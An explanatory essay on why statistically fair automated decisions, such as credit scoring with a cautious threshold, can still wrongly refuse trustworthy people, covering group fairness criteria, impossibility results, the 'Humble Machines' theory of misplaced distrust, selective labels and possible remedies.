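# Why statistically fair automated decisions can still feel unjust to the people they refuse

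## What group fairness criteria measure and whom they leave out

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated decisions about people are just. For example, a bank scores loan applicants, a welfare office ranks benefit claims for investigation, or an employer uses software to sort job applications. In each case an organisation makes the decision and someone else, the decision subject, lives with the result. Much of the field's work concerns discrimination, which it studies mainly with group fairness criteria. These criteria compare a statistic, such as the approval rate or an error rate, between groups such as women and men. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, trace them to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers proposed several definitions of fairness for educational and employment tests and showed that the definitions cannot all hold at once.

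A rule can pass these tests and still refuse many people who should have been approved. Some of them will feel, rightly or wrongly, that the organisation distrusted them for no reason. Examining one rule is the simplest way to see how decisions that pass the tests can also lead to serious complaints.

### How a scoring rule reaches a decision

A bank that makes personal loans has records of past borrowers' income, debts, missed payments, and whether they repaid. Statisticians fit a model to these records to find which features go with repayment. The model turns a new applicant's record into a score, which estimates how many out of a hundred people with similar records would repay. The bank lends to her if her score is above a set threshold. If she gets the loan, the outcome comes months or years later, when she repays or defaults.

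Many people share the same record and so get the same score. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) models people with the same recorded features as differing in what they will go on to do, though the decision procedure cannot tell them apart. If 65 out of 100 people with a certain record will repay a loan, the bank cannot tell which 65.

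A bank never finds out whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid, because they have no loan to repay. Its records therefore show its bad loans but not the good loans it failed to make.

### Three ways to compare groups

The first criterion, called statistical parity or demographic parity, requires the same approval rate for every group. US employment law has a rough version, the four-fifths rule, which treats a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. According to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), fairness researchers now use that ratio well outside employment.

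Equalised odds, or equal error rates, is a stricter criterion. Among applicants who would repay a loan, the bank must refuse the same share in every group, and among those who would default, it must approve the same share in every group. Refusing someone who would have repaid, qualified or done the job well is a wrongful refusal, and approving someone who then defaults, does not qualify or fails in the job is a wrongful approval. (Many papers call these "false negatives" and "false positives", but which term means which error depends on whether the model predicts repayment or default.) An auditor can check approval rates from the decisions alone, but checking error rates also requires the true outcomes. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) points out that these are not always available. For refused applicants, somebody has to estimate them.

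A score is calibrated if it means the same thing in every group. For example, 80% of the women and 80% of the men with a score of 80% repay. Predictive parity, a related criterion, applies only to people whose scores clear the threshold for approval, and requires the same share of them to repay in every group. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) explains that a calibrated score can still violate predictive parity, because the members of each group can be spread differently over the scores.

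### A rule that passes every test

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people apply for the same loan. In each group 800 would repay and 200 would default, so the base rate, the share of a group with the quality that the rule tries to predict, is 80% in both. Their scores have the same distribution too. The bank sets its threshold at 70%, which is high because a default costs it far more than a repaid loan earns. One way the numbers in each group could look is this:

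| Score | People | Would repay | Would default | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 500 | 480 | 20 | approved |
| 80% | 200 | 160 | 40 | approved |
| 65% | 200 | 130 | 70 | refused |
| 30% | 100 | 30 | 70 | refused |

In each group, the bank approves 640 repayers and 60 defaulters, an approval rate of 70%. In both groups it refuses 20% of repayers and approves 30% of defaulters. A given score corresponds to the same chance of repayment in both, and 91% of approved people repay. An auditor who checked every group criterion would find no disparity between the groups.

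The bank has also refused 300 people in each group, and 160 of them (53%) would have repaid, so most of the people it refused deserved a loan.

No group criterion detects this, because the criteria measure differences between groups and these groups do not differ. Smola and Smola show that if two groups have identical data, any algorithm that does not use group membership satisfies every criterion of this kind. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that when base rates are equal, giving everybody the same score meets all their fairness conditions. In the loan example that score would be 80%. If a bank gave all 2,000 applicants that score and then moved its threshold to 85%, it would lend to nobody and turn away 1,600 people who would have repaid. Its approval rates and error rates would still be equal across the groups, and its scores would be perfectly calibrated.

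Smola and Smola conclude from their result that unfairness comes from the data and not from the algorithm. That follows if unfairness is simply a difference between groups. One of the 160 might reasonably answer that the algorithm, or at least the threshold, had a lot to do with it.

Some measures do take the 160 into account. In *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018) borrow an index that economists use for income inequality. They give each person a benefit of 0 for a wrongful refusal, 1 for a correct decision and 2 for a wrongful approval, then calculate how unequally the benefits are distributed. The index splits exactly into inequality between groups and inequality within them. For the loan example it is about 0.13, all of it within the groups. Speicher and colleagues also tested existing methods for making algorithms fairer.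 The methods removed the inequality between groups, but this could be a small fraction of the total, and inequality within groups sometimes grew enough to make the total worse than before. Whether wrongful approvals belong in a measure of *unfairness* is open to argument, since someone who got an undeserved loan is unlikely to complain, but the index can be split into the two parts either way.

A more obvious remedy is to compare individuals instead of groups. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) gives several examples in which approval rates are equal but the result is, from an individual's point of view, "blatantly unfair". This can happen when a decision-maker chooses carefully in one group and at random in the other. The paper proposes instead that people who are similar with respect to the task should be treated similarly, a principle now known as individual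 fairness. Formally, someone specifies a distance between any two people, and their chances of approval may differ by no more than that distance.

Under this condition, if the distance between two applicants is the gap between their scores, the bank cannot approve everyone at 80% and no one at 65%, because they are only 15 points apart. It would have to use some sort of lottery around the threshold. But a repayer and a defaulter with the same record are at distance zero, so they must have the same odds of approval, and the repayers at 65% are no better off than the defaulters beside them. Refusing everyone also satisfies the condition. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2020) argues that a model that is fair to individuals in this sense still generalises across everyone with the same features, and that individual fairness is to that extent a special case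 of group fairness.

### Why the criteria conflict when base rates differ

The example so far assumed equal base rates. Suppose instead that only 500 of the 1,000 people in the second group can repay, and the error rates stay the same. The bank approves 80% of the 500 repayers, which is 400 people, and 30% of the 500 defaulters, which is 150. Its approval rate is then 55% in the second group and 70% in the first. Of the people it approves, 73% repay in the second group and 91% in the first. The error rates are still equal across the groups, but the approval rates and the repayment rates among approved applicants are not. The bank would also fall short of the four-fifths rule, because 55% is only about 79% of 70%.

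Calibration also fails. If repayers have the same distribution of scores in both groups, and so do defaulters, the second group now has 100 repayers and 100 defaulters with a score of 80%. Only 50% of the people with that score repay in the second group, compared with 80% in the first. Kleinberg and colleagues note that a lender who learns that the same score corresponds to a lower repayment rate in one group has an incentive to treat that group differently.

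The bank might correct the second group's scores, lowering 96% to 86%, 80% to 50%, and the rest in the same way. A given score would then mean the same chance of repayment in both groups. If the threshold stayed at 70% for everyone, only the top band of the second group would qualify. The bank would refuse 200 of that group's 500 repayers, twice the rate at which it refuses repayers in the first group. Alternatively, the bank might require equal approval rates. It would then lend to 700 people in the second group, choosing the last of them by lot from the next band of scores, and half of the group's defaulters would get a loan.

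| | First group | Second group, equal error rates | Second group, corrected scores and one threshold | Second group, equal approval rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 800 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Approved | 700 | 550 | 350 | 700 |
| Repayers refused | 160 (20%) | 100 (20%) | 200 (40%) | 52 (10%) |
| Defaulters approved | 60 (30%) | 150 (30%) | 50 (10%) | 252 (50%) |
| Approved people who repay | 91% | 73% | 86% | 64% |

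Chouldechova found the equation that ties these numbers together. She wrote it for criminal risk scores, but in the terms of the loan example it reads:

share of defaulters approved = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × share of repayers approved

Here p is the base rate and v is the share of approved people who repay. In the first group p is 0.8 and v is 640/700, so the right-hand side is 4 × 0.094 × 0.8, or 30%, which matches the share of defaulters the bank approves. In the second group p/(1 − p) is 1 instead of 4. If v stays at 91% and the bank still approves 80% of repayers, it can approve only 7.5% of defaulters. If it still approves 30% of defaulters, it would have to approve 320% of repayers, which is impossible. When the base rates differ, at least one other quantity in the equation must also differ between the groups.

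Kleinberg and colleagues proved a matching result for the scores themselves, before anyone applies a threshold. They required scores to be calibrated in each group, repayers to have the same average score in both groups, and defaulters to have the same average score in both groups. All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. Calibration makes each group's average score equal its base rate, so the gap between the two groups' average scores equals the gap in base rates. Each group's average is also a mixture of its repayers' average and its defaulters' average, weighted by the base rate. If those two averages are the same across groups, the gap between the groups' average scores is the gap in base rates multiplied by the difference between the repayers' average and the defaulters' average. When base rates differ, both statements about the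 gap can be true only if that difference is 100 percentage points, which means every repayer scores 100% and every defaulter 0%. If the conditions only nearly hold, base rates must still be nearly equal or prediction nearly perfect.

The proofs came out of a public dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants in US courts on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk label was equally predictive in both groups. Chouldechova's reanalysis of the scores of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, supported both claims. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% among Black defendants and 39% among white defendants, and with that difference, a label that predicts equally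 well in both groups must produce unequal error rates.

How bad the conflict is depends on the case. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) shows that for any score calibrated over the whole population, the various group unfairnesses, suitably weighted, add up to the score's mean squared error multiplied by the difference between a group's share of the repayers and its share of the defaulters. After the change to the example, the second group makes up 38% of all repayers and 71% of all defaulters, a gap of 33 points. A more accurate score reduces the total unfairness. A fairness adjustment that doesn't change accuracy only moves unfairness from one criterion to another, and one that reduces accuracy increases the total.

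The same identity explains why the first version of the example looked so clean. In that version, each group supplied half the repayers and half the defaulters, so the second quantity and the total were both zero, however poor the predictions were.

*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) questions the assumption that base rates are fixed. In its model, people respond to the incentives a decision rule creates, and some rules achieve both equal error rates and equal predictive value, even when the groups differ considerably. This result offers little to someone whose score depends on things she cannot change.

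Lenders can also use a different threshold for each group. With corrected scores and a cut-off of 50% for the second group, the bank restores equal error rates, but it then lends to people in the second group with a 50% chance of repaying and refuses people in the first group with a 65% chance. The review *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that strict parity between groups often requires treating similar individuals differently. Binns gives the example of an employer who adjusts a hiring model that favoured men, after which a man who missed an interview points to women with very similar qualifications who got one. Binns doubts that the principles really conflict. He thinks the two sides usually make different, unstated assumptions about where the unfairness comes from, and that the dispute would shrink if they stated them.

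Smola and Smola prove that when two groups' data differ at all, no finite list of criteria, however long, can certify that a rule treats the groups alike, even if their base rates are equal. They represent the difference between the groups as a vector in a space with very many dimensions. Each criterion checks for a difference along only one direction, so any finite list leaves some direction unchecked, and the groups may differ along it.

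### Three separate questions

In her paper proving one of the conflicts, Chouldechova warned that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Statistics can still show whether a rule is fair between groups, but people tend to confuse that question with two others, whether a person feels wronged and whether that person *was* wronged.

Two applicants in the first group might both have a score of 65%, though one would have repaid and the other would have defaulted. Both get the same refusal letter, and the same satisfactory group statistics apply to both. Either may feel insulted or simply try another bank, and their feelings need not reflect whether they would have repaid, which neither can prove. Only the one who would have repaid has met with misplaced distrust, which means treating a trustworthy person as untrustworthy. Whether the bank wronged her depends on what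 it owed her, and we can't learn that from her feelings or the audit.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* separates comparative complaints, in which someone objects to how she fared relative to others, from noncomparative ones, in which she objects that she got less than she was due, however others fared. Group criteria address the first kind. The applicant who would have repaid has a complaint that the encyclopedia lists under the second kind, that a generally accurate algorithm made a mistake about her. Some scholars would call this a matter of justice rather than fairness, though the label makes little difference to the applicant.

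Applicants' sense of injustice may not match how equally a rule treats groups or whether it decides their cases correctly. A rule may treat groups very unequally without any single applicant noticing, since nobody sees the other group's figures. A person who would have defaulted may be outraged by a correct and courteous refusal. Someone who has learned to expect refusal may quietly accept a wrongful one.

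*Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues, 2026) argues that a system may meet its technical fairness requirements and still strike the people it affects as unjust. People judge a system by their own understanding of how it works and what it considers, which may be incomplete or wrong, and they care about things the formal criteria leave out, such as respectful treatment, an adequate explanation and the right to contest a decision. This explanation is plausible, but the project is in what the paper calls an early theoretical phase, and the interviews and experiments that would test it are still to come.

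Lindermayr and colleagues also propose that a system is fair only if it passes formal checks and the people subject to its decisions judge it fair. The second condition makes sense for a designer who wants people to accept a system, but it is doubtful as a definition of fairness. It would let an organisation become fairer by writing a more soothing letter to the 160 people it wrongly refused, and it would count a rule as unfair whenever enough people misunderstood it.

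## How a cautious threshold refuses trustworthy people

The bank in the loan example turned away many people who would have repaid, because it lent only to applicants with at least a 70% chance of repayment. A bank can arrive at such a figure without prejudice or carelessness, by calculating it from what it earns on a repaid loan and what it loses on a default.

### Deriving the threshold

Let G be the bank's gain from a repaid loan, L its loss from a default, and p an applicant's chance of repaying. If the bank lends to many people with the same chance, it earns G on a share p of the loans and loses L on the rest. Its average result per loan is pG − (1 − p)L, compared with zero if it refuses. Lending is worthwhile when that average is at least zero, which is the same as

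p ≥ L/(L + G)

The right-hand side is the threshold. If a default costs the lender as much as a repaid loan earns, the threshold is 50%. But a lender earns only interest on a good loan and can lose most of the amount lent on a bad one, so L is usually much larger than G. If L is nine times G, the threshold is 90%. The 70% in the earlier example means a default costs about 2.3 times what a repaid loan earns. The German Credit dataset in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, which researchers often use to test credit models, includes a cost table in which a wrongful approval is five times as bad as a wrongful refusal. That gives a threshold of five-sixths, or about 83%.

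*Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023), following the computer scientist Charles Elkan, gives the general rule that the threshold moves whenever one kind of error becomes more or less serious relative to the other. The rule works only if the scores are real probabilities. *To do or not to do* (2021) notes that scores that only rank applicants correctly are not enough.

Suppose 100 people have a well-calibrated score of 85%, so that 85 of them would repay. With a threshold of 90%, the bank refuses all 100. If it lent to them, it would gain G on each of the 85 repaid loans and lose L on each of the 15 defaults. With L at nine times G, it would end up 50G worse off. The bank's forecast and arithmetic are correct, but it has still refused 85 people who would have repaid. Raising the threshold extends refusals to people who are more likely to repay, and at any threshold above 50%, most of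 the people just below it would have repaid.

The formula counts only the bank's costs, as research on credit models often does. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) calculates the cost of refusing a good customer from the profit the lender loses and what it can expect to gain or lose by lending to an average customer instead. This leaves out the effect on the person refused, who may have to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate or do without.

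Suppose the bank did count that. Let H be the harm of a wrongful refusal to the applicant, in the same units as G and L. Refusing someone now has an expected cost of pH, and the bank should lend when pG − (1 − p)L is at least −pH, or

p ≥ L/(L + G + H)

With L = 9, G = 1 and H = 2, the threshold falls from 90% to 75%, and the 100 people with a score of 85% get loans. The bank loses 50 on them, but refusing them would have done 170 in harm to the 85 who repay.

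Some organisations can't use the formula without a term like H. A benefits office gains no money by paying a genuine claimant. If it counted only its budget, G would be zero, the threshold would be 100%, and it would have to refuse every claim it was not certain about. To do its job, it must also give weight to the claimant's needs. If going without a benefit harms a genuine claimant three times as much as an undeserved payment costs the office, the threshold is 1/(1 + 3), or 25%.

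### The theory in *Humble Machines*

Much of the public distrusts AI systems that make decisions about people, even when those systems outperform human decision-makers. *Humble Machines* (Knowles, Richards and colleagues, 2022) suggests that this is because organisations tune the systems to avoid trusting untrustworthy people, so the systems often reject trustworthy ones, and people distrust systems that treat them as untrustworthy.

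Social scientists usually define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to harm if someone does not act as expected. Software can't be vulnerable in this sense, so Knowles and colleagues look to the organisation that owns it, which stands to lose money. They define trust as a willingness to accept costs that are possible but unlikely, and distrust as an unwillingness to accept them. The threshold separates the two, so refusing someone a loan, tenancy or job interview is a distrustful decision. Knowles and colleagues add that people can reasonably see refusals this way "even if they are not statistically unfair". This follows because distrust, on their definition, depends on how a person compares with the threshold, not on how one group compares with another. For example, a bank that sets a threshold of 90% for two groups with identical records distrusts both equally.

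They also argue that a distrustful system tends to misjudge people, for two reasons. The first, they say, is that a very high threshold sits in the tail of the distribution of applicants, where weak and possibly accidental correlations have undue influence. They mention hiring software that rated candidates more favourably in video interviews if there was a bookcase in the background.

Part of this is simple arithmetic. If 80% of applicants repay and the threshold is 90%, the bank will refuse someone about whom it knows nothing else. She needs evidence in her favour to get a loan, and a minor mark on her record can cancel it. For example, a feature that is 1.2 times as common among defaulters as among repayers takes a person from 91% to 89%. But weak signals decide cases near any threshold, and the same feature would take someone from 51% to 46%. A high threshold matters more in a population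 of mostly reliable people, because more of them have scores near it. Whether the signals are also accidental depends on the model and its data, and Knowles and colleagues support this point with hypothetical curves rather than measurements. (The formula in their appendix also has the costs of the two errors the wrong way round, although the curves move in the right direction.)

Their other reason is that distrust can seem to confirm itself. An organisation that expects many applicants to be dishonest will take a large number of refusals as a sign that its system works.

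In the loan example, 800 of the 1,000 people in the first group would repay, but suppose the bank believes that only half would. It then lowers all their scores, 96% to 86%, 80% to 50%, and so on. The same adjustment was correct for the second group, where half really would default. With its threshold still at 70%, the bank now lends only to the top 500. It expected half of the group to be unreliable and has turned half of them away, so nothing seems wrong, though 320 of the 500 people it refused would have repaid. Its one clue is that the people it lends to repay 96% of the time, when it expected 86%. A lender that compares its forecasts with results would notice this, which weakens the argument in the case of lending. A benefits office would discover a similar mistake only if it went back and checked claims it had already approved.

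### The Indiana and Post Office cases

Knowles and colleagues illustrate the theory with two public scandals. In Indiana, the governor funded an automated system to decide who was eligible for welfare because he assumed the existing system was wasteful and full of fraud. Thousands of people lost benefits they were entitled to. An automated message told them they had shown a "failure to cooperate in establishing eligibility", which could mean that a form was unsigned. Some could no longer afford food or medical treatment.

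In 2000, the UK Post Office introduced faulty accounting software that showed shortfalls at certain branches. The Post Office assumed that the people running those branches had stolen the money. It made them pay the difference, many lost their jobs, and more than 700 were prosecuted for theft, fraud or false accounting. Courts later overturned convictions, but by then at least four people had reportedly taken their own lives.

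Both cases show how much harm a false accusation can do and how an organisation's suspicion can keep it from seeing its own mistake. They are weak evidence for the rest of the theory, because neither system was accurate or, as far as anyone has shown, statistically fair. The Post Office software made accounting errors, not predictions, so no choice of threshold would have helped. A bank that refuses someone with an 85% chance of repaying also doesn't accuse her of anything as specific as theft. Knowles and colleagues hold that every unfavourable decision carries some accusation of untrustworthiness, but they accept that the accusation hurts much more when it concerns a person's integrity than her ability.

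### Why nobody learns who would have repaid

A bank's records don't show which refused applicants would have repaid their loans. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because only some cases receive a "label", meaning a known outcome. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with decisions about bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, no one can observe whether he would have returned to court or committed another crime, which is what a risk score is meant to predict.

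The problem also affects fairness audits. According to the same paper, researchers found that testing credit algorithms only on approved applicants systematically misrepresents their accuracy and fairness for all applicants. A bank could therefore report equal error rates in good faith without knowing whether they were equal among the people it refused.

Lenders have long used "reject inference" to estimate how refused applicants would have behaved. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) lists several methods, such as giving extra weight to approved borrowers who resemble the refused, or extending the pattern seen above the threshold to people below it. Both rely on data from people who got loans. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections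 for a biased sample often fail here, even when the records contain every relevant fact. For example, a bank that has never lent to anyone with a certain kind of record has no such borrower to give extra weight to.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that when experienced decision-makers consistently agree on a type of case, the model can use their agreement in place of the missing outcome. This could work well where the decision-makers are reliable, but if they all share the same unfounded suspicion, the model will learn that too.

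*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) instead uses disagreement between decision-makers. If one loan officer refuses an applicant whom a more lenient colleague would have approved, the colleague's borrowers provide information about the people the first officer refused. But this works only for applicants whom the most lenient officer would approve. If no officer lends to people with a score of 30%, there are no repayment records to check that score against.

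### Predicted effects on the people refused

*Humble Machines* predicts that people whom organisations wrongly distrust will resent it, become discouraged and turn against such systems in general, and that one low score will lead to further refusals elsewhere. The evidence for these effects varies widely in strength.

#### Resentment

Knowles and colleagues think ill will is a legitimate response when someone fails to recognise evidence of one's trustworthiness. *The Empathy Gap* (D'Cruz, Kidder and Varshney, 2022) describes a letter to a *Guardian* advice column that shows what such evidence might be. The writer, GH, had missed three payments on a student overdraft while she was in an abusive relationship and had no money of her own. Her bank recorded a default in 2016. After leaving her partner and learning of the default, she immediately began repaying £60 a month. In 2020 her credit score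 was still keeping her from buying a home.

D'Cruz and colleagues accept that a score like GH's might be an accurate forecast, but they object that it does not measure trustworthiness. Abuse excuses her missed payments, so they don't reflect badly on her character, but a forecasting system would consider the abuse only if doing so improved its forecasts. They believe people still inevitably take the verdict "too risky" as a judgement of their character. Kidder, D'Cruz and Varshney (2024), in *Empathy and the Right to Be an Exception*, extend the argument to large language models, which they say attribute feelings and intentions by recognising patterns in text rather than by empathy. A current language model could probably pick out the excuse in GH's letter. That might satisfy her if she wants a better decision, but it might not if she wants someone to understand her.

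One letter shows that the reaction exists but not how common it is. The closest experiments are about control at work. Economists often find that when an employer imposes a minimum standard, some workers read it as distrust and do less than they otherwise would. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling (2025), in *Performance consequences of automated workplace control*, had 244 people, nearly all students, move sliders on a screen for a small payment per slider. In some rounds a worker earned nothing unless she placed a minimum number correctly. Afterwards she could send up to 100 points to the "employer" she had worked for. The experimenters tripled whatever she sent, and the employer chose how much to return. Workers who had been controlled in this way were less likely to send anything, but the amounts they sent did not fall significantly. Only 23 of the 240 workers in the analysis sent nothing.

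Burdin, Halliday and Landini (2018) found in a laboratory experiment that workers rewarded employers who chose not to control them, rather than punishing those who did. If the same is true of lending, a refusal does more to lose the goodwill that approval would have earned than to create hostility. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling also cite work in which the bad effects of control vanished when people considered it legitimate. Many refused applicants may well accept that a bank has to be careful.

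#### Demoralisation

People who are trusted have a reason to live up to that trust. Knowles and colleagues suggest that people who are repeatedly distrusted lose this reason and may begin to behave in ways that get them refused again. D'Cruz and colleagues report a study by Slepian and Ames in which judgements of strangers' faces predicted how honestly those strangers behaved in a game. The study linked the two through the strangers' own expectations of whether others would trust them. The finding fits this suggestion, but it concerns impressions built up over a lifetime and does not show that a few refused applications would have the same effect.

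Newer experiments suggest that the way a lender extends trust affects repayment. In *Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026), borrowers in a modified trust game were less likely to repay if the lender had delegated the decision, and least likely if the lender had delegated it to an algorithm. The financial incentives were the same in each case. Borrowers said this was because the lender seemed to have made little effort. In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), players in a trust game also gave back less when an AI system made the other player's decision, and they said they cared less about equality then.

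These borrowers and players had been trusted, so the experiments do not show how refusal affects people. But they do complicate the theory, because if people feel less obligation when software approves them, approving more people by software will do less to encourage trustworthy behaviour than Knowles and colleagues might hope. The threshold formula treats p as a fact about the applicant, but in these experiments it also depended on who or what made the decision.

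#### Alienation

Someone who can't make sense of a refusal may explain it through earlier experiences of injustice. Knowles and colleagues describe how she might come to feel that she is the wrong kind of person for these systems and eventually feel contempt for AI as a whole. They cite a 2020 British survey in which most people said they would not trust algorithms to decide any aspect of their lives.

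The survey does not show that refusals caused this attitude. People's behaviour is also less consistent than their answers suggest. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026) reviews economic experiments since 2020 and concludes that they support neither a simple aversion to algorithms nor a simple preference for them. People sometimes reject useful systems because they distrust the institution behind them, and sometimes rely too much on poor systems.

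#### One low score in many decisions

The best-supported effect, and the least psychological, is that a low credit score can count against people well outside lending. According to Knowles and colleagues, a low score can make it harder to get a mobile phone contract or rent a flat and can raise the price of car insurance, and employers may check credit records even for jobs that don't involve handling money. Each organisation sees the score but not the circumstances behind it, so a landlord may judge a person's character by a score that fell because a hospital stay led to missed payments.

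Some refusals also create new evidence against the people refused. Someone who can't rent in an affluent area takes a flat in a poorer one, and her new postcode may count against her in the next decision. Someone employers keep rejecting eventually becomes "long-term unemployed", which some hiring software treats as a bad sign in itself.

Shared scores also concentrate errors on the same people. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 20% of good applicants. If their errors were unrelated, only about 3 in 10,000 good applicants would be refused by all five. If all five use the same score and threshold, one in five good applicants cannot borrow from any of them. Real lenders fall between these extremes. *Humble Machines* establishes that the channels exist but does not measure how many people they affect or how much those people lose.

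### Whether software can distrust anyone

Software has no attitudes, as Knowles and colleagues acknowledge, so an applicant who feels that a computer distrusts her could be mistaken. But the researchers call trust and distrust a useful frame, and say that people can reasonably attribute these attitudes to a system's human owners. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust, most philosophers would use the word outside relationships between people only where the case shares important features with those relationships.

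A refused loan shares some of these features. Managers chose the threshold to protect themselves from applicants who might let them down, and they could have chosen another. But they never saw this applicant's file, and nobody involved has an opinion of her.

Even if we look only at the managers, the definition in *Humble Machines* also leaves no room between trust and distrust. D'Cruz, who co-wrote that paper, points out in *Trust and Distrust* that not trusting someone is different from distrusting them. A person can suspend judgement and wait to see, while distrust usually involves some insecurity, cynicism, contempt or fear. Under the *Humble Machines* definition, a bank with a threshold of 90% would distrust a person it thinks will very probably repay.

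It seems better to say that such a bank declines to rely on her, but it still treats her as it treats people it expects to default. That is enough for misplaced distrust, even if nobody dislikes or suspects her. The refusal letter also leaves out her score, so she can't tell whether it was 85% or 20%. If she learned that the bank thought fairly well of her, she might feel better about the refusal or even more frustrated by it.

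*Hidden Costs of Control Under Aligned Monetary Incentives* found that people responded less badly to restrictions when the restrictions came from impersonal rules. In Dorner and Fellner-Röhling's experiment, control by an algorithm reduced workers' willingness to trust about as much as control by a person, but exploratory results suggested that workers saw control by a person more negatively. Together with the lending experiment, these results suggest that people may take less offence at a machine's refusal and feel less bound by its approval. They don't support a strong version of the theory, in which automation makes distrust especially insulting.

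### Remedies and their costs

The remedies in *Humble Machines* come from humble trust, which the philosopher Jason D'Cruz developed for relations between people. D'Cruz asks those with power over others to be sceptical of their own feelings of distrust, curious about who might respond well to trust, and committed to avoiding distrust of the trustworthy. He does not ask them to trust everyone. Knowles and colleagues apply this by proposing changes to the information a system uses, the outcomes it learns from and how heavily different errors count in setting its threshold.

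#### More information about unusual applicants

A lender can easily score a person with an ordinary job, a mortgage and a long credit history, but someone who has recently immigrated or never had a bank account may get a low score only because the lender knows little about her. Knowles and colleagues want organisations to look for other evidence. Lenders in Kenya, for example, score people without bank accounts using data from their mobile phones. Another approach is to keep collecting information about an applicant until the system's estimate is no longer too uncertain.

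More information about applicants can benefit both them and the bank. Suppose a bank with a threshold of 90% refuses 200 people who each score 85%, of whom 170 would repay. Further information then splits them into 100 people with a 95% chance of repaying and 100 with a 75% chance. The bank can now lend to the first 100 and, if the loss on a default (L) is nine times the gain on a repaid loan (G), earn 50G. Wrongful refusals fall from 170 to 75, though those 75 people are worse off in one respect, because their score has dropped from 85% to 75%.

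Collecting the data costs money, and the loss of privacy falls mainly on people who already have trouble getting credit. It may also be hard to get the information to the right place. Credit agencies let someone like GH add a "notice of correction" of up to 200 words to her report to explain what happened, but she has to make sure every agency has it. Knowles and colleagues know of no system that processes these notices automatically, and warn that a notice can draw attention to the entry it explains.

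#### Counting the cost of a wrongful refusal

Knowles and colleagues propose giving the two errors more equal weight, and H does this in the formula. In the loan example, the bank refused 200 people in each group with a score of 65%. It would have approved them if it had set H, the weight on a wrongful refusal, to about a quarter of its profit on a repaid loan. In each group, 130 more repayers and 70 more defaulters would have got loans, and the bank's profit would have fallen by about 33G, or 67G across both groups.

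Somebody has to bear that loss, perhaps the bank's shareholders, other borrowers through higher interest, or taxpayers if the state guarantees the loans. Knowles and colleagues admit that the harm from misplaced distrust is hard to connect to an organisation's profits, so a bank that competes with stricter lenders has little reason to include H unless a regulator requires it. There is also no agreed way to measure H, which will differ between a refused holiday loan and a refused benefit.

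The defaulters bear costs too. A person who borrows and can't repay ends up with debts and a damaged credit record, which then follows her into other decisions. If D is the harm of a default to the borrower, the threshold becomes

(L + D)/(L + D + G + H)

With L = 9, G = 1 and H = 2 as before, a D of 3 raises the threshold from 75% to 80%, and a D of 18 returns it to 90%. In general, concern for applicants lowers the threshold only if D/H, the applicant's harm from a default relative to a wrongful refusal, is less than L/G, the lender's loss from a default relative to a missed profit. That is probably true of a small loan with a modest penalty for default. It may be false of a large, expensive one, in which case a cautious lender protects some of its applicants as well as itself. *Humble Machines* says little about these applicants.

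Moving the threshold doesn't remove wrongful refusals either. At 75%, the bank still refuses people with a score of 74%, nearly three-quarters of whom would repay. Knowles and colleagues therefore combine a lower threshold with other measures, such as passing uncertain cases to a person.

#### Trial approvals below the threshold

The most direct solution to the selective labels problem is to approve some people whom the rule would refuse and see what they do. Knowles and colleagues suggest turning the threshold into a band within which applicants are approved at random. They also describe Dennis Wei's method, which starts with a lenient threshold and tightens it as outcomes come in. With this method, early applicants may get loans that later applicants with the same records are refused.

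Trials show the lender whether its scores are right, but they need a lot of people. Suppose the bank lends to 100 applicants with a score of 85%, at an expected loss of 50G. The share who repay will be uncertain by about plus or minus 7 percentage points, which is too much to tell 85% from the threshold of 90%. To get within 2 points, the bank would need about 1,200 loans, at an expected loss of 600G. The trial is a good investment if the bank has been underrating a large group of people, because it can then lend to them profitably for years. If the scores were right, the bank has spent about 600G to confirm them, and about 180 borrowers have defaulted on debts they would not otherwise have had.

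Trials are easier to run in hiring than in lending. An employer can interview some of the candidates it would otherwise reject, which takes about an hour each and leaves nobody in debt.

Nair, Vejsbjerg and colleagues (2025), in *Humble AI in the real-world*, tried out a related idea on a widely used hiring platform. They repeatedly hid random parts of each candidate's record and rescored it to see how much the score depended on particular details. For each job, they assumed a pool of 1,000 candidates and a recruiter with time to look at 50. Once the researchers allowed for the uncertainty in the scores, most candidates were indistinguishable. The new ranking also overlapped little with the platform's usual one. On a scale where 1 means complete overlap, the overlap was below 0.35 for 15 of the 16 jobs, including one where it was zero.

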